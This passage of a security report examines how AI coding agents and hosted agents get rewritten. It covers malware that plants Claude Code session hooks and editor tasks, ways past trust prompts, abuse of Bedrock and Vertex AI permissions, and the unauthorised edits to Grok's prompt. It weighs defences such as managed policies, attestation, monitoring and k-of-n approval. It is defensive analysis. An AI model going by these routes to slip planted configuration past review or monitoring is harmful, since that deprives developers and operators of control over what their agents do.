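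Installing one of the SAP packages started a worm that collected passwords and access keys and committed two files to the repositories it could reach. One was a Claude Code settings file with a hook that ran the malware at the start of each session. The other was a task for the Visual Studio Code editor that ran it whenever somebody opened the folder. A colleague who had never installed the packages could therefore run the malware by opening a shared project.

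*Mini Shai Hulud and SAP Compromise*, by another security firm, SafeDep, confirms the editor task from the worm's code and reports that the malware fetched up to 50 branches of a repository to look for places to commit its files. The analysis shows no Claude Code hook, though SafeDep tells victims to search the agent's settings folder. The detailed evidence for the hook therefore comes mainly from Likhith.

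Nobody has published a count of the repositories that received a hook. The Hacker News' *SAP-Related npm Packages Compromised* (2026) reports more than 1,100 repositories bearing the worm's description, and SafeDep describes a similar number as poisoned projects. But Likhith found that the worm creates these repositories on victims' accounts to hold stolen data, so the figure is evidence of widespread theft and can't be used to estimate how often the worm changed agent settings.

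The malicious commits carried Claude's name and a message about updating dependencies. The security firm Mend claims in *Shai-Hulud Strikes SAP* that the attackers used an AI assistant's own access to GitHub, which hosts the repositories, but other evidence points to impersonation. Anyone can type any author name into a commit, Likhith found no verified signature, and SafeDep traced the activity in SAP's repository to a developer's compromised account. Commits therefore need review even when they carry a familiar agent's name.

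Planted settings also make clean-up harder. SAP's *FAQ MiniShai Hulud npm Developer Package* (2026) warns that uninstalling or downgrading the packages may leave altered editor settings behind. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* describes a later wave that added session-start hooks for Claude Code and Codex, both on the infected machine and through commits. SafeDep's *DirtyBlanket* mentions six popular repositories that received hooks for Claude Code and Visual Studio Code through a hijacked GitHub component.

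The evidence is weaker for five other npm packages, which SafeDep's campaign page, *Claude Code Hook Backdoors*, dates to 13 May 2026. Singh found in *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* that two accounts had published them within an hour under names similar to well-known packages. Each contained the same Linux program, which ran during installation, and a Claude Code settings file with a hook to run it again at every session. OSV's *MAL-2026-3648* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malware, lists three of the packages and describes the same hook.

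The settings file came inside the package's own folder, several levels below the project's main folder, but Anthropic documents that Claude Code reads shared project settings from the folder where the session is working. A developer who opens the project normally would therefore not load the package's file, so its location doesn't support Singh's conclusion that the malicious program would run at every Claude Code session in the affected project. A person or program would first have to copy the file to the main folder, and the hook would also need to find the malicious program from there. Singh mentions copying as a possibility but doesn't show the malware doing it. The attackers apparently intended a lasting backdoor, but only the attack at installation is well documented.

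### Code that runs before the first prompt

Codex and Claude Code both ask developers whether they trust a project. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examines what can run after a developer agrees but before they send the agent its first message. In a campaign Microsoft described, attackers posing as recruiters persuaded developers to copy and trust malicious projects as part of a job application.

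Since version 0.129.0, Codex has required a second decision from the user before it runs a hook, unless the hook is in centrally managed configuration. It computes a digest of the hook's definition and skips the hook until the user has reviewed it. The hooks that the later worm planted for Codex therefore shouldn't run on an updated machine until the user has reviewed them, unless the malware can also alter the stored approvals. The digest covers only the definition, not any script that the hook runs. Hossen measured the same weakness in approvals of a single file.

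Datadog Security Labs also found a way around the hook review. A project's Codex configuration can list a local MCP server and the command that starts it. Once the user trusts the project, Codex starts the server automatically, without a second review and before the model calls any of its tools. The server can be any program in the repository.

The test on Claude Code used an environment variable instead. Claude Code runs Git during startup to learn about the repository, and the operating system finds Git by searching a list of folders stored in that variable. The test project's settings put one of its own folders first in the list, so Claude Code ran the project's substitute for Git. The substitute could then pass the request to the real Git, and the session continued as usual. Datadog Security Labs' diagram of these tests, *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review*, gives the version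 as 2.1.185 on a Mac. Newer versions may behave differently, but according to Anthropic's documentation, later releases still apply most of a project's environment variables after the developer trusts it.

### Central settings that a project cannot override

An organisation can set a policy that takes precedence over all other settings. In Claude Code, administrators can block all hooks from user and project files, ignore those files' permission rules, and restrict MCP servers to an approved list, according to PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*. On any machine with the policy in force, the hook restriction would have stopped the hook that the April worm committed.

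Each restriction covers one kind of setting. Blocking project hooks does not stop the substitute for Git, which is set through an environment variable. Administrators could set that variable centrally, but Datadog Security Labs warns that a list of dangerous variables will always be incomplete, since any program can define its own. The instruction file is even harder to control with such restrictions. Codex needed no special permission to add a delay to the program, because its job was to edit source code.

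Managed settings also have gaps. Anthropic notes that they apply only to Claude Code, and that a developer with administrator rights on a machine can edit a policy stored there. A policy on the developer's machine does not reach sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud, so Anthropic advises organisations to deliver one from its servers as well.

If an organization uses both, Claude Code by default applies the highest-ranked policy it finds and ignores most of the others without a warning. An administrator who adds a short policy in the web console could therefore switch off much of a stricter one on every laptop. Anthropic offers a setting that combines the policies and a status command that lists the ones Claude Code skipped.

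Claude Code does not always stop when it cannot load a policy. If the policy file on a machine is malformed, Claude Code refuses to start. If the operating system denies access to the file and no other policy exists, every session starts without the policy. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, *Configure server-managed settings (public beta)*, describes a similar gap on first launch, when a failed download leaves Claude Code running without the central policy. After deploying a policy, an administrator should check that it is active on each kind of machine and session.

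### Read-only files and mandatory review

Making configuration read-only prevents an agent from rewriting its own instructions. Blockchain.News reports that NVIDIA's January 2026 guidance forbids agents from ever modifying hooks or MCP server definitions and leaves those edits to people. The guidance recommends that the operating system enforce this, because the agent's software cannot monitor what another program does once the agent has started it.

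In the Codex test, the library wrote AGENTS.md, so a rule on the agent's file-editing tool would have had no effect. Protecting existing files would not have been enough if the project did not already have an AGENTS.md. The operating system therefore has to prevent every program in the environment from creating a file with that name. Even this does not stop a malicious commit, which reaches the folder when the developer downloads a colleague's work.

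A repository can require a second person to approve any change to instruction files, settings, hooks and tool lists before it reaches the main branch. This stops a worm with a stolen token only if the repository also rejects direct pushes, and a file planted on an unprotected branch still affects anyone who opens that branch. SafeDep points out that reviewers who check source code but skip editor settings would have missed the April worm's task. Review also misses files that are never committed to the repository, such as the AGENTS.md in NVIDIA's test.

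Choosing which files to review is also difficult. Datadog Security Labs provides a search for common agent settings, but treats the results as places to investigate, not proof of safety. An ordinary-looking program in a folder can matter as much as a hook if the agent runs it by mistake.

### Alerts and new trust requests

Claude Code can run a hook when it detects a change to a settings file, and a security team could use that hook to send an alert. Anthropic documents two limits. Most edits take effect immediately in the running session, so the alert may arrive after the damage is done. The hook also doesn't run for managed settings delivered through the web console or the organisation's device-management system. Changes made while Claude Code is closed presumably go unreported too, so detecting them requires a separate monitor on the machine.

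Datadog Security Labs recommends watching what the agent's software does as well as what its files contain. A coding agent that starts Git or Python from inside the project folder before the developer has typed anything deserves attention. Legitimate tools sometimes do the same, so the team has to combine several signs, such as the program's location and start time, to avoid too many false alarms.

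A new trust request blocks the change until the developer decides. Codex does this for hook definitions, and Cursor has done it for MCP entries since its July 2025 fix. To cover the routes that Datadog Security Labs found, the request would have to depend on a digest of the project's whole authority set, not only of its settings files.

Datadog Security Labs advises developers to assume that trusting an unfamiliar project's folder means running its code, and to open the project in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. This protects the developer's machine and keys even if every other check fails, but it does less to protect the code the agent produces. In NVIDIA's test, Codex ran in an isolated environment, and the five-minute delay still left that environment in an ordinary pull request.

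## How administrative permissions can rewrite an agent on a hosted platform

When a company builds its agent on a cloud provider's platform, the agent's prompt, tools, workflow and guardrail are entries in the company's account with the provider, and there may be no workspace folder for an attacker to write to. Staff change these entries in a web console or through the provider's API, and the provider checks each call against the caller's permissions. An attacker with the right permission can rewrite the agent using the same calls its developers make.

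In March 2026, Eli Shparaga, a researcher at the security firm XM Cyber, described in The Hacker News what an attacker could do with individual permissions in Amazon Bedrock, the AI platform of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Every attack route in the article starts from a permission the attacker already holds, and Shparaga does not claim to have found a flaw in Bedrock.

A commercial partner of the outlet contributed the article. It advises companies to map the attack paths through their systems, and XM Cyber sells software for that purpose. Shparaga describes the routes as validated, but the article contains no test set-up or results and names no victim. AWS documentation supports much of the account, although it shows that some of the attacks need an extra step.

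### The parts of a Bedrock agent

A Bedrock agent combines a model with a base prompt and one or more action groups. An action group lists actions the agent may take, such as looking up an order, and describes the information each one needs. A Lambda function, a small program that AWS runs on request, often carries out these actions.

A flow is Bedrock's form of a workflow, and its steps are called nodes. A node might run a function or store data, and a condition node applies a rule to decide which step comes next. A managed prompt is a template that a company stores once and uses in several agents or flows. Bedrock's guardrails filter toxic content, block prompt injection and remove personal data.

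AWS has since renamed the agent service. According to its *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, the service closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing agents keep running and the calls that update them still work. AWS has set no end date and recommends moving to AgentCore, a newer platform with its own settings for prompts, tools and guardrails. A company that moves will therefore have a similar set of permissions to protect.

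### What each permission allows

AWS names most permissions after the call they allow. The table applies Shparaga's account to the refund agent.

| Permission | What a holder could alter | Possible effect at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| UpdateAgent | The agent's base prompt | The agent reveals its instructions and the details of its tools |
| CreateAgentActionGroup, with UpdateAgent | The agent's tools | A new tool creates user accounts or edits the order database |
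| UpdateFunctionCode | The code behind an existing tool | The order lookup still works, but also sends each order to the attacker |
| UpdateFlow | The steps, conditions and encryption key of a flow | An extra step copies customers' messages, or a condition lets large refunds through |
| UpdateGuardrail or DeleteGuardrail | The strength of the filters, or whether they exist | Card numbers leave in outgoing mail |
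| UpdatePrompt | A template that several agents may share | One edit changes the refund agent and every other agent that uses the template |

Shparaga's other routes involve the company documents that agents search and Bedrock's logs, which an attacker could redirect or delete.

UpdateFunctionCode is a Lambda permission, so someone who holds it may have no Bedrock permissions. An administrator who inspected the agent after an attack using it would find the prompt, action groups and flow unchanged. Hossen's approved workflows had the same weakness when someone changed a file they referred to.

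### A changed condition in the refund flow

Suppose the shop runs its refund workflow as a Bedrock flow and enforces the $200 limit only in a condition node. An outsider has stolen the session of a developer who has permission to edit and publish flows.

The outsider changes the figure in the condition to $2,000, but the change does not affect customers' requests yet. AWS's *Deploy a flow to your application using versions and aliases* explains that edits affect only a working draft. To publish the draft, a user creates a version, a numbered snapshot that cannot be changed. The shop's application calls an alias, a fixed name that points to one of these versions. The outsider therefore creates version 13 and points the alias to it instead of version 12.

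An accomplice then asks for a refund of $1,900 on a real order. The flow looks up the order and confirms that it is within the return window and that the amount meets the condition. The payment tool receives a correctly formed request for the right customer, the guardrail finds no card number to block, and the agent sends its usual polite message.

Each step after the condition works as its developers intended. A record of the run would show a valid order, a satisfied condition and a completed payment. To find the cause, an investigator would have to compare version 13 with version 12 or notice that somebody moved the alias.

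The article in The Hacker News attributes the changed condition to UpdateFlow alone. With only that permission, the outsider could normally change just the draft and would have to wait for a colleague to publish it. However, AWS's *FlowAliasRoutingConfigurationListItem* lists the draft as a permitted target for an alias. If the shop had pointed its production alias at the draft during testing and forgotten to change it back, an edit could reach customers without anyone publishing a new version or changing the alias.

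### The comparison with ordinary misconfiguration

A sceptic could reasonably call all this ordinary permission misconfiguration. Anyone allowed to rewrite a company's payment software could always make it overpay, even without a language model, and the remedy has long been to give fewer people that right. Shparaga similarly blames a single identity with too many privileges.

Shparaga's article also says that changing a managed prompt alters the agent's behaviour without redeploying the application, so tools that watch for new releases may miss the change. AWS's *Evolve agent prompts, tool calls, and configurations to reflect evolving business needs* presents the same property as an advantage. It advises companies to have agents refer to prompts by an identifier, so that staff can update a prompt without releasing new code.

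Many older systems also let staff change important settings without a release, so the problem isn't new. The reply is weaker for flows, which somebody has to publish, and it doesn't apply to a Lambda function, where the attacker deploys new code.

A company might restrict who can edit its payment code but let a dozen support staff edit the prompt that determines when the agent calls that code. AWS observes that most organisations apply none of their usual software controls, such as version history, review and testing, to prompts. Its *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* warns against assuming that prompt changes are low-risk because they involve no code. Dehghantanha places the system prompt alongside the model's weights in the trusted computing base, the components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system.

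The sceptic is right about the cause and mostly right about the remedy, but a permission review that covers only code and databases would miss several of the routes in the table.

### Findings on Google's platform

Customers are not always responsible for the excess privilege. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) examined Agent Engine, a service for running agents on Google's Vertex AI platform. With permission to update a deployed agent, they hid their own code in a currency-conversion tool. When a query made the agent call the tool, the code gave them control of the machine running the agent.

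From there, they obtained the credentials of a service agent, an account that Google creates for the platform's own work. By default, this account could read every chat session, the agents' stored memories and files in the project's storage. The attacker needed no storage permission, because the deployment process accepted files from a public storage area in any Google Cloud account.

Shparaga described people on Bedrock misusing rights they had been granted. On Vertex AI, the update permission also let its holder gain rights that the customer had never granted them. Google told the researchers that the service was "working as intended" but passed the report to its product team. Customers who judged the permission by its name would have underestimated what it allowed.

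Both accounts come from XM Cyber, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, separately investigated Vertex AI and reported that an attacker could use an agent to compromise a customer's wider Google Cloud environment. Google then revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses accounts and agents.

Unit 42 also found that a starter toolkit for AgentCore created default roles that covered the whole AWS account instead of one agent. An attacker who controlled one agent could run the other agents, download their software, and read or alter their memories. AWS told Unit 42 that companies should never use these roles in production, and added a warning to its documentation.

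These findings began with a compromised agent, so they don't show who could rewrite one. But anyone who rewrote an agent with such a role would gain its access to the other agents. A company therefore has to limit both the agent's role and who can edit it.

### Separate rights to edit and to publish

Because editing a draft and moving an alias are separate API calls, a company can give the two permissions to different people. At the shop, developers could edit the refund flow while only a release manager could publish it. Someone who stole a developer's session could then change the draft but not the version customers use.

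The release manager still has to publish the content that a colleague reviewed, and a Bedrock shortcut for agents makes this easy to get wrong. According to AWS's *Deploy an agent*, if somebody updates an alias without naming a version, Bedrock creates a new version and points the alias to it. A malicious developer could wait until the review was over, edit the draft and let the release manager publish the unreviewed changes. It is safer to create a numbered version first, review it, and then point the alias to that number.

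Fixed versions also don't cover everything an agent uses. The snapshot preserves the flow or agent, but the code of a Lambda function is a separate resource with its own update permission, so the shop has to record and check an approved version of the function too. On AgentCore, AWS lets a workflow call an existing agent set-up and substitute a different model, system prompt or tools for that run.

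Managed prompts need the same separation. AWS recommends four stages (draft, review, active and archived) and says that automated approval steps, rather than convention, should control the move between them. But an approval step in a release pipeline doesn't stop someone who can call UpdatePrompt directly. The control works only if the pipeline has that permission in production and individual people do not.

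Alternatively, the shop can keep the prompt out of Bedrock's prompt store. Separate AWS guidance describes "prompts as code", where production prompts are files in the application's repository and go through the same review and testing as other code. A commit then sets the exact version of the prompt along with the rest of the application. Changing a sentence in the prompt takes longer this way, but the delay seems reasonable for an agent that can send money.

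### Narrow roles and organisation-wide denials

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* advises companies to start each role with no permissions and add only those its task requires. The guidance mainly covers agents' roles, but the method also works for staff. AWS offers a tool that proposes a narrower set of permissions based on the calls a role has actually made. Its proposals need some care, because if an attacker has been using a role for months, the record of its calls will include the attacker's.

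A permission boundary limits what a role can do, even if somebody later adds permissions to it. Without one, a refund agent that can edit roles could grant itself the right to change its own flow. AWS also recommends temporary credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes, and granting higher rights only during a particular operation. Short-lived credentials make a stolen key less useful, but an attacker may need a valid one for less than a minute, because moving an alias takes only one call.

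Companies with several AWS accounts can also set service control policies, which apply across the organisation. The shop could use one to block every role except the release role from changing production aliases. The block would hold even if an administrator in the production account granted somebody the permission. A person with control over the organisation's policies could still remove it.

To follow AWS's advice, a company has to know which permissions are dangerous, and the names don't always make this obvious. Shparaga and Hasson give an example from a different Vertex AI service, which runs large computing jobs on a cluster of machines. Google's standard "Viewer" role sounds read-only, but two of its permissions were enough to open a session with full control of the cluster's main machine.

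### Alerts on configuration calls

When prevention fails, security software can still search for suspicious changes in the records of CloudTrail, the AWS service that logs calls made in an account. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Agent or Action Group Manipulation* (2026) is a ready-made rule that covers eight calls, including those that update an agent, add an action group or move an agent's alias. It also covers PrepareAgent, the call that makes an edited agent configuration live.

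The rule raises an alert only when the identity making the call has not made any of the eight calls in the previous seven days. This keeps the number of alerts manageable, because developers change agents often. But an attacker using the session of a developer who edited an agent on Monday could make another change on Wednesday without triggering an alert. Elastic suggests that companies exempt release pipelines that cause too many false alarms. The rule would then not detect an attacker who takes over an exempted pipeline.

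Elastic's list doesn't include changes to flows, so it would have missed the altered refund limit. The *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Updated* rule on the site RuleHound detects updates to guardrails, so it would have missed the change too. The shop would need its own rules for the calls that edit a flow, create a version and move a flow's alias, and for changes to managed prompts and Lambda functions. If it moved to AgentCore, it would also need rules for that platform's configuration calls, such as the ones AWS lists for updating a gateway, the component that connects an agent to its tools.

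AWS can also pass these events to EventBridge, which can respond automatically to chosen events. However, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock events* says that AWS services deliver events to CloudTrail on a "best effort basis", so a change may not trigger an alert.

After an alert, the shop will want to know which refunds went through the altered flow. CloudTrail may not list them, because customers have to set up recording of agent and flow alias activity themselves, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. The payment service's records would be a better place to start.

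Most of these alerts will concern legitimate work. Elastic advises investigators to check who made the call, where it came from and whether a matching change request exists. For the refund flow, the change request is probably the most useful check, because the outsider used a familiar developer's stolen session, but nobody at the shop asked for a limit of $2,000.

### An attacker who can move the alias

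If the stolen session belongs to the release manager instead, the fact that nobody can alter version 12 no longer protects customers. The attacker can point the alias to another version, and the application will run that one.

The attacker may not need to write a malicious version. If version 9 dates from before the shop introduced its refund limit, moving the alias back to version 9 removes the limit. A search for suspicious edits would find none, since the shop's own developers wrote version 9 and a reviewer approved it. The attacker could restore the alias an hour later, leaving the configuration as it was. Deleting old versions reduces this risk, but it also removes evidence and possible recovery points. An attacker who can delete versions could also remove version 12, so the shop should keep a copy somewhere else.

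Letting very few people move the alias would be simplest, but staff need the same call in an emergency. AWS recommends being able to restore an earlier version of an agent's behaviour in under five minutes, and moving an alias is the quick way to do this in Bedrock. The call that moves an agent's alias can also pause the agent entirely. If only one release manager has this permission, a faulty or compromised agent may keep paying refunds until that person is available.

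AWS's advice on rollback suggests a way around this. It recommends that companies designate a known-good baseline for each agent and have an automated workflow restore it when staff approve or when quality measurements fall too far. Night staff could have permission to start this workflow but not to move the alias themselves. An attacker who stole one of their sessions could then return the agent to the baseline but not choose any other version.

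The shop can also compare the running configuration with the approved one. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* recommends automatic checks that find and reverse unauthorised changes. For the refund agent, these checks should cover the alias's target, the managed prompt and the Lambda functions' code. The release manager's session must not be able to change the record of the approved configuration. Refunds can still go out between the attacker's change and the next check.

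Gradual releases offer less protection against an attacker than against honest mistakes. AWS recommends sending a new version 5–10% of traffic at first and watching its quality measurements, but an attacker who controls the routing can skip this stage. The measurements might not reveal fraud anyway, because a flow that approves large refunds quickly could look like an improvement in customer service.

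The shop can avoid depending on the alias for payments by setting the $200 limit in the payment service, where finance staff with separate accounts control it. The altered flow would still send its request for $1,900, but the payment service would refuse it.

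## Malicious administrators and the division of their powers

The payment service could refuse the $1,900 refund because the release manager's stolen session gave no access to the finance staff's accounts. In a company where one administrator runs the refund flow, the payment limit, the approval records and the log, no such separation would block a malicious change.

A malicious administrator can use their own account during working hours to make a change that the platform allows. This may leave none of the signs that other attackers tend to leave, such as a login from an unfamiliar country or a file with the wrong digest. The change passes the permission check because the account has the right to make it, but passing doesn't show that the company wanted the change. The same person may also be able to approve the change, edit the record of what the company approved and dismiss the alert.

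### Two changes to Grok's prompt

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. The company reversed the change when users complained.

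The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) gives a slightly different account, in which a review reportedly missed the change before a larger update. This matters because a missing review needs a different remedy from a careless one. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* quotes a former xAI engineer who publicly asked whether people could change the prompt without review.

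In May, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects, including baseball. VentureBeat printed xAI's explanation in full. The company said that an unauthorised modification at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It said that the change had "circumvented" its existing review process for prompts, and announced three measures:

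- xAI would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.
- Additional checks would prevent employees from changing the prompt without review.
- A monitoring team would work around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that CNBC and Gizmodo each confirmed the pattern in Grok's replies. The explanation, however, comes only from xAI, which did not publish the altered text, name the person responsible or describe how the change got past review. Grok told users that a rogue employee had done it and offered what it claimed was the wording of the instruction, but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that language models can invent such details. The company's promise to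 restrict employees suggests that it blamed one, but its statement doesn't rule out an outsider with a stolen session.

If xAI's account is accurate, the company had a review process in May, but someone could still edit the live prompt without going through it. The digest check on the refund agent's releases would prevent that if the servers applied it to the prompt and the person who edits the prompt could not edit the list of approved digests.

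### The promised measures since May 2025

Grok failed publicly again less than two months later, when it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which changed code that fed into the bot and brought old instructions back into use, and that the company described this as a mistake rather than sabotage.

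The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day, and xAI said it noticed the bad replies that morning. If the round-the-clock team was already working, it did not stop the bot overnight. The additional checks on prompt edits may not have applied, because the update changed other code. Hossen found the same gap with delegated files.

The published prompts were also incomplete. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Willison noted that one of the lines xAI blamed for the July replies never appeared in the history of its published prompts. xAI was updating the prompt repository by hand, and Willison recommended that it publish each prompt automatically on deployment.

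xAI did keep publishing for some months. Willison (2025) linked to several changes that it made public later in July. In November, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited the company with regular publication and found no comparable openness at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

By spring 2026, Willison (2026) was describing Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the prompts of its chat systems. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automatic listing of software projects, showed at the end of May that xAI had last changed its repository six months earlier. The listing is weak evidence by itself, but it fits Willison's remark. In July 2026, xAI released the code of its coding agent, Grok Build, including the prompts. Willison (2026) found only one commit, so readers could not see how the prompts had changed.

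Publication therefore seems to have stopped for the chatbot, at least for a while. Outsiders can judge the other two measures only by Grok's behaviour, because they can't see who approves changes inside xAI or who monitors Grok at night.

### Published prompts and running prompts

Even a carefully maintained repository wouldn't show which prompt Grok was using. The published file and the live prompt are separate copies, and readers on GitHub can't access the servers. Publishing a digest wouldn't help, since the company could compute it from the published file instead of the live prompt.

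Users sometimes get a chatbot to repeat its prompt, which is how the February instruction was discovered. An answer obtained this way may be partly invented, and the operator may send different prompts to different users. A published prompt can also be accurate but incomplete. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's published prompts omit the descriptions of some tools.

Administrators can also change a chatbot without editing its prompt. In April 2025, The Decoder found that Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as leading spreaders of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected an adjustment to the model or its outputs. Its tests can't establish the cause, but they show why someone who reads only the prompt could miss a change in the system.

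### Remote attestation and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

With remote attestation, the evidence comes from the server's hardware instead of the operator's web page. As the server starts, a protected chip records digests of the software the server loads and signs a report of them with a key that the administrators cannot extract. A client can check the signature and compare the digests with a list of acceptable software.

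Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, combines such reports with a public list of its server software. The service handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple enters the digest of each production software image in a transparency log, a public record whose keeper can't alter past entries undetected. It also makes the images available for researchers to inspect. Before sending a request, the user's device checks that the server's attested software is in the log. The device then encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it.

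If an Apple administrator secretly installed a modified image on a server, devices would therefore refuse to send it requests. To get requests, the administrator would have to put the image on the public list, where researchers could find it. Apple also says it left out remote log-in tools, which would have let an administrator change a server after the check.

A company could apply this design to an agent's prompt, but the hardware would have to measure the prompt too. If the software downloads its prompt from a database after starting, the hardware's report may be correct even though the prompt is malicious. To prevent this, the software would need to refuse any prompt that is not on the public list. To keep its prompts secret, a company could list only their digests. Outsiders would then know that somebody had changed the prompt, but not what it said.

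At the shop, the payment service could demand an attestation report before accepting a refund from the agent. This would stop an administrator from running an unlisted version, but several problems would remain:

- An approved image can contain a flaw or a hidden malicious function that no reviewer has noticed.
- The report describes the agent's own server, so it says nothing about the parcel tracker on the delivery company's machines.
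- The shop has to trust the maker of the chip and whoever decides which images go on the list.

If one administrator can add images to that list, attestation will faithfully confirm that the server is running the administrator's malicious version.

### Operators who drop a revocation

Agents often depend on a separate service to decide what they may do, and the people who run that service can cheat as well. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tests this with SAGA, an existing system for governing communication between agents. SAGA's central service, the Provider, keeps a register of users and agents. Each owner sets rules for who may contact their agent, and the Provider checks these rules and gives a permitted caller a one-time key to start the conversation. An owner whose agent has gone wrong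 can ask the Provider to revoke it.

The Provider consists of a controller, which handles requests, and a database, which stores the register. Each part runs as several copies, or replicas, so that the service survives a failure. With 2f+1 replicas, the service can tolerate f of them crashing. A compromised replica can do more harm than a crashed one because it can keep running and return false answers, which engineers call Byzantine behaviour. The attacker in the study controls up to f controller replicas and a similar minority of database replicas, possibly including the leader that coordinates the others.

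If an owner discovers that an attacker has taken over an agent and revokes it, a compromised controller can discard the request and reply that it succeeded. A compromised database can likewise acknowledge the change without storing it. In both cases the agent keeps its access, and the owner has no reason to try again. These attacks were among 16 that Laws and colleagues carried out. Others registered users without an identity check or let forbidden agents communicate.

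They then compared several defences with the original service.

| Defence | How it works | Measured cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine agreement | Replicas must agree on every operation, even if some lie | About 1% of the original throughput on the most common requests | A compromised replica can still leak data |
| Monitoring | A separate verifier compares requests and replies with what the database stored | About 95% of the original throughput | Detection comes shortly after the attack, and the verifier must be honest |
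| Auditing | Users send test requests with known correct answers | About 85% of the original throughput | The Provider may recognise the tests |
| Hybrid | Sensitive agents get Byzantine agreement, and others get monitoring | As little as twice the original delay | Most agents have only the weaker protection |

Byzantine agreement needs 3f+1 replicas to tolerate f malicious ones, so tolerating one takes four replicas instead of three. Three of the four must agree on any decision. Any two groups of three share at least two replicas, at least one of which is honest, so the malicious replica can't get the two groups to confirm contradictory decisions.

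For an agent that contacts the Provider only occasionally, the delay matters more than the large loss of throughput. In trials of three office tasks, agreement raised the delay at the Provider from about 0.3 to 2.5 seconds, while the language models spent between 8 and 34 seconds working. A small number of high-risk agents could reasonably tolerate this slowdown, but a busy service for thousands of agents probably couldn't.

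How quickly auditing catches a cheating Provider depends on how often it cheats. Let α be the chance that the Provider cheats on a given request, q the chance that a test detects the cheating, m the number of tests in each cycle and δ the time between cycles. One cycle detects cheating with probability s = 1 − (1 − αq)^m, and the expected time to detection is δ/s. In the experiment, the Provider cheated on 30% of requests and three effective tests ran every 15 seconds, so the formula gives about 23 seconds. If the Provider cheated on only one request in a thousand, detection would take about 83 minutes.

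A malicious administrator could do even better by dropping one particular revocation and answering every test correctly. The formula doesn't cover this case because it holds only if the tests are a fair sample of all requests. The owner's best response is to test the revocation that matters by trying to reach the revoked agent from an account the Provider can't link to the owner.

Monitoring is better suited to such a targeted attack because it compares every request with its result. It caught every attack that Laws and colleagues injected, after a brief delay. But they assume that the cloud operator runs the verifier honestly. If the same administrator manages both the Provider and the verifier, the comparison is worthless. Byzantine agreement has a similar limit, since four replicas can tolerate only one compromised replica, and an administrator who can log in to all four can compromise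 them all. To protect the service from its own staff, the company has to assign a different administrator to each replica.

### KedgeFlow and the trusted administrator

A system can restrict a compromised agent tightly and still depend on the person who writes its rules. In *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), an agent can change a protected system only through a gateway, and only with a signed permission for that exact action. Each permission works once. When 6,560 simultaneous attempts competed for 82 permissions, exactly one attempt succeeded for each permission.

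He and Yu state that a compromised policy administrator or issuer of permissions breaks their assumptions. The gateway would then receive a properly signed permission for a harmful action and carry out that action. In a test with a deliberately loose policy, the system authorised an undesirable change, which showed the same limit. Tallam and Podala Narasimha similarly trust the top of their systems, but He and Yu are unusually explicit about what happens when that trust fails.

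KedgeFlow divides its work among nine roles, several of which may run in one process. He and Yu warn that if a process is compromised, every role in it is at risk. Similarly, a company gains little from separating the staff roles of editor, approver and auditor if one person holds all three accounts or can reset their passwords.

### Approval by k of n people

A company can avoid relying on one administrator by requiring approval from any k of n designated people. An attacker then has to get k approvals through bribery, stolen credentials or deception. But work stalls when more than n − k approvers are unavailable.

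The table compares four rules under invented odds. Each approver has a 5% chance of being under an attacker's control and a 20% chance of being unavailable, independently of the others.

| Rule | Approvers the attacker needs | Absences the rule tolerates | Chance that the attacker has enough | Chance that work stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.7% | 10% |
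| 2 of 5 | 2 | 3 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.1% | 6% |

Under these odds, 3 of 5 is both safer and more available than 2 of 3. It also takes more staff and a third approval for every change, so 2 of 3 may be the sensible choice for a routine prompt edit. Adding approvers without raising k gives an attacker more people from whom to obtain the required approvals. Going from 2 of 3 to 2 of 5 almost eliminates delays but triples the attacker's chance of success.

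Real approvers are rarely independent. If a change needs approval from k = 3 of five people and all five use the same login system, its administrator may be able to reset three passwords and approve the change alone. Approvers can reduce this risk by signing the digest of each change with keys on separate hardware devices, and the servers can check for k valid signatures before loading the change. Changes to the list of approvers, the value of k and the software that checks the signatures need at least the same protection, because an administrator could otherwise lower k first.

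The company also has to decide whether the person who proposes a change counts as an approver. If the proposer does count, a malicious developer under a 2-of-3 rule needs only one colleague's approval, which an honest colleague may give in a hurry.

### Emergency access

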